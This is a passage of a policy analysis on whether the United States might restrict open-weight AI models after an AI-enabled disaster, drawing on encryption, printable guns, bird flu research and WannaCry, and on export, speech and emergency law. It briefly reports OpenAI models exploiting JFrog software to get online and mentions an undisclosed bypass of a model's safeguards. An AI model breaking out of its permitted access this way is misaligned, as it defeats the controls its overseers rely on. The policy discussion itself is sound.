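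Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams more help, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A small company that had never applied would be in the same position as Hugging Face in July. It would also have to send its stolen passwords to another company for analysis.

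### The letter and the alliance

The July 24 letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories argue that open weights spread AI through the economy, create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall the copies. They see this as a reason to give defenders equally good models and to let many researchers look for weaknesses. The letter mentions neither Kimi nor the Hugging Face attack.

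Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Most had something to gain from open ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia profits from every extra model that needs its chips. Cloud companies can rent out the machines that run open models, and software companies can build on them without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but the companies would probably keep supporting open models even if the evidence changed.

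OpenAI's position was more mixed. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which has published an open model of its own, told Axios that Chinese advances were no argument against openness. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on July 23 that he did not support a ban, Fortune (2026) reported. Still, OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter when it first came out. They signed over the weekend, after coverage had focused on their absence, according to Techdirt (2026). They gave up little by signing, because the letter asks nothing of its signatories, and a company that signs after two days of criticism may drop its support under heavier criticism.

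The Open Secure AI Alliance followed on Monday, July 27. Its members promise to build and share open tools for defending computer systems. Nvidia's announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, centres on Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It opposes "blanket restrictions" but accepts rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse. More than 100 organisations eventually joined, including JFrog, whose software OpenAI's models had exploited to get online. OpenAI and Google are not listed as partners.

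### Amodei's statement and its critics

Anthropic signed nothing. Sacks accused it of trying to "kneecap" open source, and the investor Bill Gurley said that open weights competed with its business strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* also accused the company of inconsistency. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had switched both off worldwide. It complained then that the order achieved little because other companies' models offered the same abilities. Supporters of open weights were now making much the same argument against a ban on Chinese models. The Next Web also gave Anthropic's best answer, that selling access to a model you still control is different from publishing it.

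On July 27 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese weights would protect companies like his from competition, but it would not stop an attack, because the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses.

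Amodei had two worries. The larger was that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He did not care whether such models were open. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China and crack down on large-scale distillation. The smaller worry was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would be misaligned, pursuing aims nobody intended. He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones here, and he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to agree to them.

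He also disputed the letter's claim that open models favour defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

Techdirt, a blog that has long opposed restrictions on technology, was unconvinced. It said Amodei opposed a ban on open models but would ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". It objected mainly to a crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous models however developers made them, the crackdown would remove cheaper rivals without improving safety. Techdirt overlooked Amodei's stated reason, which was China's military power. But Anthropic does have a direct commercial interest, since it was the company Moonshot had allegedly copied.

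Techdirt expected legally required testing to become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies could afford, giving them a "moat", though it didn't go so far as to call the tests a ban. Amodei had partly answered this objection two days earlier, in a statement praising industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The exemption would address the cost for small developers, and a company able to train a model with trillions of parameters could presumably pay for a safety test too.

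The exemption does not settle what happens when a capable open model fails testing. A closed developer could add filters, watch its customers and try again, but users can strip the filters from published weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and supporting only harmless open models could by then mean supporting none of the best ones. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether the risks of open models can be reduced, and mentioned research on training methods that might make them safer. If that research fails, a strict test would keep the strongest open models off the market even if no law mentioned open weights.

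### Who would oppose restrictions after a disaster

The defenders of open weights published their letter four days after Axios's report and three days after OpenAI's admission. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by August 3. They could probably respond to a disaster within a day or two, because they now have an alliance, a text and a list of members. Nobody built a comparable group of companies in favour of restrictions.

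The campaign's effect is harder to judge. By August 5 the White House had settled on a voluntary arrangement for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the arrangement explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The letter may deserve only some of the credit, because the signatories were partly asking for something the administration already wanted to give. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) shows that senior officials were already defending open-weight models in the week the letter appeared, while threatening Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation.

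The coalition was less able to protect Chinese developers, whose treatment was still undecided in August. In its letter, it accepts legal action against unlawful copying from closed models. It also argues in terms of American leadership, which would make it awkward to defend Moonshot after an attack on American hospitals. The coalition could therefore fail to stop a restriction on one Chinese company's weights even if it could stop a general ban. Such a restriction would still count as mainly restricting open release by the test used here.

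The coalition would also be weaker after a disaster caused with an open model than it was in July. The victim in July was a company that believes in open weights and defended them while it was still investigating. Hospitals or banks would be less forgiving, and two financial companies, Capital One and Visa, are members of the alliance. OpenAI and Google could change their minds again, this time for a commercial reason. Nvidia and the cloud companies would probably keep fighting a general ban because their interests would be the same as before, perhaps by offering testing or customer checks instead.

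Even a fast campaign might come after the government's first order. In June the government acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, and about 100 security experts published their protest three days after that. An industry coalition is more likely to narrow an emergency measure, or keep it from becoming permanent, than to prevent it.

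## How have governments treated other dangerous tools that anyone can copy?

Governments have faced a similar problem with encryption software, files for printing guns, research on a more contagious bird flu, and a stolen American hacking tool, all of which anyone with a copy could pass on. Officials tried to stop publication in some of these cases, but mostly before anyone had used the information to cause harm. After attacks, they more often imposed duties on someone other than the publisher or gave up on new rules.

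### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Americans could write and use any encryption they liked at home, so the controls mainly affected software companies with foreign customers, many of which sold a weaker version abroad. No single attack prompted the controls. Officials warned in general terms that widespread strong encryption would cripple their ability to track criminals and terrorists (Schwartz, 2000, *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules*).

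The export rules worked poorly for free software. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over illegal export, then dropped the case without charges. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which the rules did not cover, and people in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

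The government also tried to change the products themselves. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose messages certain officials could decode, and abandoned it after a public outcry. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill to ban the manufacture, distribution or import of any encryption product without a built-in way for the government to read the contents (a "backdoor"). The ban would have been a real restriction on release, but the full House never voted on the bill, according to Zeus News' *Congress Mulls Stiff Crypto Laws*.

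Meanwhile the export controls weakened in stages. At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control (Bureau of Export Administration, *Encryption*). The Congressional Research Service (2001) describes the later steps. In 1998 the government relaxed the rules for medium-strength products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it linked to terrorism. The final rules came out in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), who both worked at the computer company Sun Microsystems, write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the rules grew out of a "protracted tug of war" between the government and the computer industry, and that the industry saw them as a victory. Exporters still had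 to go through reviews and file reports, but the rules no longer kept strong encryption from ordinary people abroad.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 tested whether this looser policy would survive a disaster. On September 13 Senator Judd Gregg called for a global "new regime" that would give police access to private keys, and he repeated the call six days later, according to EPIC's *Cryptography Policy*. By mid-October Gregg's spokesman said the senator had "no intention" of introducing a bill, McCullagh (2001) reported in *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*. That same month Congress did pass the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider surveillance powers but left encryption alone.

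Much the same happened after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A week later Senator Richard Burr said that an encryption law was urgent. In February 2016 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone one of the attackers had used. Apple fought the order, arguing that only Congress could authorise such a demand, Fortune (2016) reported. The department withdrew its request after an outside party found another way into the phone, according to Fortune's coverage of a bill Burr was drafting with Senator Dianne Feinstein. The bill would have required companies to comply with court orders for encrypted data. Technology companies attacked it, and the senators never formally introduced it, Cockerham reported in *Feinstein Encryption Bill, Opposed by Silicon Valley, Likely Dead*.

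Companies did less well in Britain and Australia, where laws passed in 2016 and 2018, respectively, let officials order communications companies to help them access encrypted data. But even these laws apply to companies that run services or supply equipment, and people can still publish encryption code.

Encryption had a political advantage that open models only partly share. Banks and shops depended on it, so a backdoor would have weakened the defences of the people officials wanted to protect. Open models can help defenders too, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. But a hospital that would be in serious trouble without encryption might be unaffected if the next Kimi model's weights were not released.

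### Printable gun files

Few businesses needed printable guns, and governments were much more willing to restrict them. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted the plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them nearly 100,000 times in two days, according to *Cody Wilson, 2A group reach settlement with Feds* (2018). The State Department then demanded that the company take the plans down, saying that posting them online could count as exporting arms. It warned Wilson that he could go to jail, according to ABA Journal's *Lawsuit settlement will allow online blueprints for 3D-printed guns*. The company complied, but other websites kept copies.

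The department acted without waiting for a shooting. It already had rules on technical data about weapons, so it needed only a letter to apply them.

The restriction lasted five years. The company sued in 2015 and lost its early requests for a court order allowing publication. In April 2018 the government was still arguing in court that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it abandoned that position and agreed to settle, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The settlement allowed the company to publish from August 1.

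Several states sued, and a federal judge blocked the change at the last moment. According to Lawfare, the State Department had probably broken the rules for changing a regulation, because its public notice had not mentioned printable guns. Litigation kept the old controls in place until May 2021, when the files moved to the Commerce Department's export rules (Federal Register, 2021). Those rules still cover some gun files posted online.

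New Jersey went further than the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the state made it a crime to distribute gun-printing code to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's licence. According to Judge Krause's appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the company adapted by mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards for a few months. Since 2020 it has distributed them online again, but it screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. The court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge in February 2026, and the company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

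The New Jersey law therefore changed the behavior of a publisher with a known address, but it probably had much less effect on people who share the files anonymously. A developer of open weights could screen downloaders in the same way, but one approved downloader could repost the file for everyone else.

In 2022, when kits and printers were a growing source of guns that police could not trace, federal regulators turned to physical parts. They required sellers of gun-building kits to put serial numbers on them and follow the same rules as sellers of finished guns, and the Supreme Court later upheld the requirement. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that federal authorities received about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. The figures do not show how many were printed.

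In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police say the killer probably used a 3D-printed gun. heise online's *New York to tighten crackdown on 3D-printed weapons* cites the killing as part of the background to measures Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026. Hochul signed the resulting law in May, about 17 months after the killing.

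A New York law will require 3D printers sold in the state to carry software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and refuses to print close matches. A panel of experts has to recommend standards first, and the requirement can't start before 2029. It will start later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready. The same law makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without the right licences, according to Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

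California followed in September 2026 with a weaker version. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), an earlier draft would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software from December 2029. The final law depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the software. If it has not done so by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one, so the ban may never take effect. California already allowed lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun-printing code.

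Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Digital rights campaigners expect the software to block harmless objects too, such as pipes and wall hooks. Farrar makes a better case for such rules, arguing that removing the easy option may put off most would-be gunmakers even if determined ones get around it. The same argument would apply to AI, since a rule that stopped only careless or unskilled criminals could have stopped the intruder in the Korean bank case.

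### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

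In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice had no legal force, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked, without success, for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both came out by the end of June.

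The Dutch government used a binding rule. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, because European Union law controls the export of technology that could help make biological weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence within days, in April 2012, so the requirement delayed publication very little. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

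Limits on funding mattered more in the long run. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until the government had a new policy. These measures mainly bound scientists who depended on federal money. They also worked at an earlier stage than a publication rule, because they could prevent an experiment from being run at all.

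### WannaCry

Only WannaCry came close to the kind of disaster considered here. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to take over other computers on a network. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of the trusts that run public hospitals, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Later research found no clear increase in deaths.

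The most direct proposals concerned the agencies that had made the tool. Microsoft argued that governments should report flaws to software companies instead of hoarding them. A few days after the attack, American senators introduced a bill to set in law how agencies decide which flaws to keep secret. Congress did not pass it. In November the White House published the rules of its existing process, but people outside the government could do little to enforce them.

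Britain imposed binding duties on the kinds of organisations that had been attacked. From May 2018, hospitals and other essential services had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to £17 million. The rules implemented a 2016 European directive, so Britain would have adopted them anyway. South Korea's regulators made a similar choice after the bank breaches of 2026. The United States also pursued the attackers, blaming North Korea in December 2017 and charging a North Korean programmer the following year, but it has not been able to arrest him.

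No major government responded by banning the publication of code that exploits security flaws. In December 2017 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, even loosened their rule on hacking software so that researchers could share details of flaws across borders more easily. By then a ban could not have removed EternalBlue from circulation. Another attack, NotPetya, had used it in June 2017 and caused far more financial damage than WannaCry.

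### Publication rules mostly came before the harm

The table shows the first binding measure after each event.

| Event | First binding measure | Time taken | Did it restrict publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011 | Dutch export licence | Months | Yes, briefly |
| Liberator plans posted, May 2013 | State Department demand to remove them | Days | Yes |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | None on encryption | – | No |
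| San Bernardino shooting, December 2015 | Court order to Apple, later withdrawn | 11 weeks | No |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | British security rules for essential services | A year | No |
| Killing of Brian Thompson, December 2024 | New York's law on printers and gun files | 17 months | Partly |

The Dutch licence and the order to Wilson both relied on existing rules and came before anyone had misused the information. After the four attacks, only New York restricted publication, and it regulated printers in the same law. Its felony for distributing code will probably apply to people before the printer requirement does, so by the test used here the state restricted publication first.

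This pattern probably has two causes. After an attack, copies are already circulating, so a ban on publication does nothing about the tool people fear. New restrictions on publication also usually need legislation, which gives opponents time to organise. Senator Gregg's proposal lasted about a month, and the campaign against Burr and Feinstein's draft began before they had officially released it.

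Existing powers may therefore matter more than public anger. New Zealand's response to the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings fits this explanation, since its chief censor used an existing law to ban the gunman's video within days. If a government already has a power that covers AI weights when a disaster happens, we should expect it to consider using that power immediately. If it has to pass a law first, the older cases suggest that hospitals, platforms or police will get new duties or powers sooner than developers face a publishing ban.

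These cases support only a modest forecast, because none of them shows what a government would do if a freely copied tool were clearly responsible for hundreds of deaths. Nearly 3,000 people died on September 11, but encryption did not cause their deaths, and there was little evidence that the hijackers had relied on it. The printed gun killed one person.

### Where AI weights are different

A hobbyist can design a gun part and a good student can write encryption software, but only a few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier. If the companies that publish their weights stopped, the models anyone can download would improve more slowly. Restricting future releases could therefore be more effective for AI than it was for guns or encryption. Flu research is the closest match to AI, because few laboratories could do the experiments. American officials had influence over those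 laboratories because they paid for much of the research, but they don't fund Moonshot's work. To get similar control over AI companies, a government would have to do something like require licences to train large models or limit the supply of chips.

The size of the files also helps regulators. PGP fitted into books, and anyone could email the Liberator plans, but most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro have to go through a hosting platform. Those platforms are in roughly the same position as New York's printers, but they can also watch how a customer behaves over time and close the account. But people can run smaller models, such as the Qwen model that Uren discussed, on their own computers without a platform.

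Models also go out of date, whereas the Liberator plans work as well now as they did in 2013. A hacking model loses some of its value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so attackers will want its successors. This makes the argument that "it's already out there" weaker for AI. Security duties may also look less adequate than they did in 2017, when one Windows update could stop EternalBlue, because no single update can protect a hospital against a model that keeps finding new flaws.

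The biggest political difference between encryption and open-weight models is probably where they come from. In the 1990s, American companies wanted to sell encryption products abroad and could argue that export controls handed customers to foreign rivals. The leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers, which have few employees or voters in the United States to defend them. American businesses that use the models would complain about restrictions, but giving up a foreign supplier is easier than holding back a domestic industry. On this point, the American treatment of Huawei, DJI and TikTok is a better guide than the fight over encryption.

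## Could the United States lawfully stop the publication or use of weights?

The Commerce Department can use export rules against an AI company within hours. In June 2026 it used them to take two of Anthropic's closed models off the market. The rules exclude anything already published, so they are poorly suited to an open-weight model once its weights are online. Commerce could probably extend them to future releases by rewriting a regulation, and courts would then have to decide how far free speech protects weights. Congress would probably have to pass a law to stop Americans in general from running copies they have already downloaded.

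### The export rules stop at publication

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to the employee's home country. The rules were written to cover things like unpublished weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls such weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because the file is the technology itself.

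The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes from US export controls unclassified technology and software that somebody has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. An American company that puts weights on Hugging Face under an ordinary open-source licence therefore seems to take them outside the rules. Some developers use licences that limit who may redistribute the weights, and Commerce could argue that those models never counted as published. That argument would be awkward to make, because Commerce would be penalising the more cautious developers.

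The Biden administration followed this principle when it first put weights on the control list. Its January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Commerce used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's ability. The rule exempted all open-weight models, whatever their size. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign government could download the open model instead.

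The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, contrasted the new policy with the previous year's, when Washington was "debating a ban on open weight models". At the time, the administration opposed export controls on open weights. Ten months later it imposed them on closed weights, so a policy of this kind can change quickly.

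### Could Commerce add weights to the exceptions?

The export rules still cover two kinds of published material: files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its main part, and some encryption software. The encryption exception dates from the 1990s, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) warned exporters that the usual guidance on publication did not apply to encryption programs moved from the munitions list.

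The gun exception is the closer model for a rule on weights. It covers only files that a machine can use directly, not books and articles about gunsmithing, and a machine can use weights directly too. Commerce could add a similar paragraph for the weights of any model that can, for example, break into a defended test network without help. An American company would then need a licence before posting such weights where foreigners could download them.

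It could still offer the file to Americans after checking each person's identity, as Defense Distributed does with its gun plans. An earlier essay in Just Security objected that such checks would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

The exception for gun files applied even to plans that had been online for years. A similar exception for weights could probably apply to models already on American websites, because the platform would export the file each time a foreigner downloaded it. The rule would therefore be useful after a disaster, when the weights that worried people most would already be public.

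The encryption exception suggests a milder rule. Most people who publish free encryption software now have to do no more than notify the government, and many don't have to do even that. Requiring two or three weeks' notice before anyone publishes powerful weights would not by itself stop a release, but it would give government testers time to examine the model and officials time to object.

Either version would take two steps. Commerce would first have to put weights back on its control list, since the gun exception only covers listed items, and then amend section 734.7. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a holding category Commerce can use for technology not yet on the list. Export rules are largely exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first, and Commerce issued the January 2025 rule in a form that let it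 take comments afterwards. The paperwork could therefore take only weeks, though defining which models are dangerous enough might take longer.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreigner in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

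Fable was essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use, and officials were worried about a way to bypass them. Rozenshtein says a partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the method. David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about.

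Lutnick's letter was what the department calls an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from now on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

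The letter cited two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the second as an odd basis for a worldwide order, since it applies to only a few countries and the letter did not explain how those services would use the models.

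The bigger legal problem is whether using a closed model counts as an export at all. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the weights. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and according to Mayer Brown those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

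Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can distil any model they have access to, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that distilling a model is laborious in much the same way as working out a program's original code from its machine-readable form. Commerce does not count it as an export when a company gives that machine-readable form to a foreigner in the United States, even though an engineer can recover the original code from it.

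Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that might work better. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, could themselves be controlled technology. Just Security had made a similar argument about missile designs, which are as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. But under this theory the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

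An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The courts may therefore never rule on whether the order was lawful.

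The order still worked. Deliberately breaking export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company with 90 minutes to decide will usually obey first and contest the order later. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials aimed the order at foreigners because export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available. If so, we should expect them to use export control again after a disaster, even where it fits badly.

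### Why the same letter would fail against downloaded weights

Anthropic could obey the order by switching its models off. If Commerce sent the same letter to the developer of an open-weight model, the developer could only remove the weights from its own page and withhold technical help from foreigners. Neither step would affect copies already downloaded. The letter would bind only the company that received it, so Commerce would have to write to each platform that held a copy.

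The government's legal position would also be weaker. The letter to Anthropic was legally doubtful because users never received the weights. With an open release, foreigners do receive them, but section 734.7 excludes published weights from the export rules. Until Commerce amends that section, an order against a published model would be open to a fairly simple lawsuit. Export law therefore works best after training ends and before release, when nobody outside the developer has seen the weights.

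Customers can also go elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic, under a licence that lets anyone run and redistribute it. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see the timing as a deliberate response, though Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. They argue that such orders lead foreign customers to avoid depending on American AI. That drawback doesn't make the controls unlawful, but it may be one reason they lasted less than three weeks.

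### Would free speech protect weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get permission before they publish. Requiring a licence to post weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

The main precedents are two encryption cases. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to express ideas to each other. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline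 for a decision and offered no proper review by a court. The ruling did not last as a precedent, because the court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In his case, another appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges said the government may still regulate what code does when it has a good enough reason. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new, looser rules, so they never decided whether the old licensing system was lawful.

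Weights are harder to describe as speech than source code is, because a training program sets the numbers and nobody can read a trillion of them to learn what the developer thinks. A Lawfare essay concluded that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, called this "poppycock" and predicted that people would soon print weights on T-shirts, as activists had done with encryption code in the 1990s.

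There are better arguments that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Researchers publish them so that others can examine and build on their work, which is close to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. People also use models to write, and TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to restrict what AI produces would fail in court. If AI outputs are protected, a ban on weights would restrict a tool for making protected speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink for a similar reason.

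The government would probably rely on a 2001 case in which an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the order dealt with what the program did when run. Officials could make the same argument about a model that breaks into hospital networks. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) study whether the law should treat weights as expression or as something functional. The answer will probably decide how strictly a court examines a ban.

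Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Judging by the Bernstein ruling, those protections would be written standards, a short deadline for licensing decisions and quick access to a judge. A rule with these protections would probably survive a court challenge if it covered only models with a proven ability to do serious harm, especially after an attack had killed people. A secret letter with no standards, like the one Anthropic received, would be much easier to challenge.

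Restrictions on open weights also face legal obstacles besides free speech. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In 2024, for example, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Judges would therefore be less likely to accept the Commerce Department's reading if it stretched a 2018 law to cover something Congress had not discussed.

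The government may also win in court too late for it to matter. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Emergency powers and supply-chain rules

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It is the basis of most American sanctions. After an attack, the Treasury could use it against the attackers and the foreigners who helped them. The sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review, so the Treasury could also forbid American cloud companies to serve the people it sanctions.

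The act is hard to use against an American company that publishes weights, because the threat has to come from abroad. Congress also barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The customer who sued over Fable argued that the model and its answers were informational materials too. Downloadable weights may fit the exemption better than a closed model does, because they are a finished file that people share, like a recording. The government would reply that weights are more like a machine than a book.

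The rules on foreign technology in American supply chains are no better suited to this case. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block technology from countries it considers foreign adversaries. The order was written with imports in mind, so it matters a great deal for Chinese models but hardly at all for American ones. It might apply to an American model if a Chinese company published its own modified version.

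The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of Claude. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Huamani (2026), *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

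If officials ordered federal agencies to stop buying or using a model because criminals had attacked hospitals with it, they would have a better reason than the one Judge Lin rejected. The order would apply to those agencies and perhaps their contractors, but other businesses could keep using the model.

### What Washington could still control after the download

Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are the companies that people rely on to get or run a large model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Washington should abandon export controls that don't work, but agrees that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

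#### Download sites

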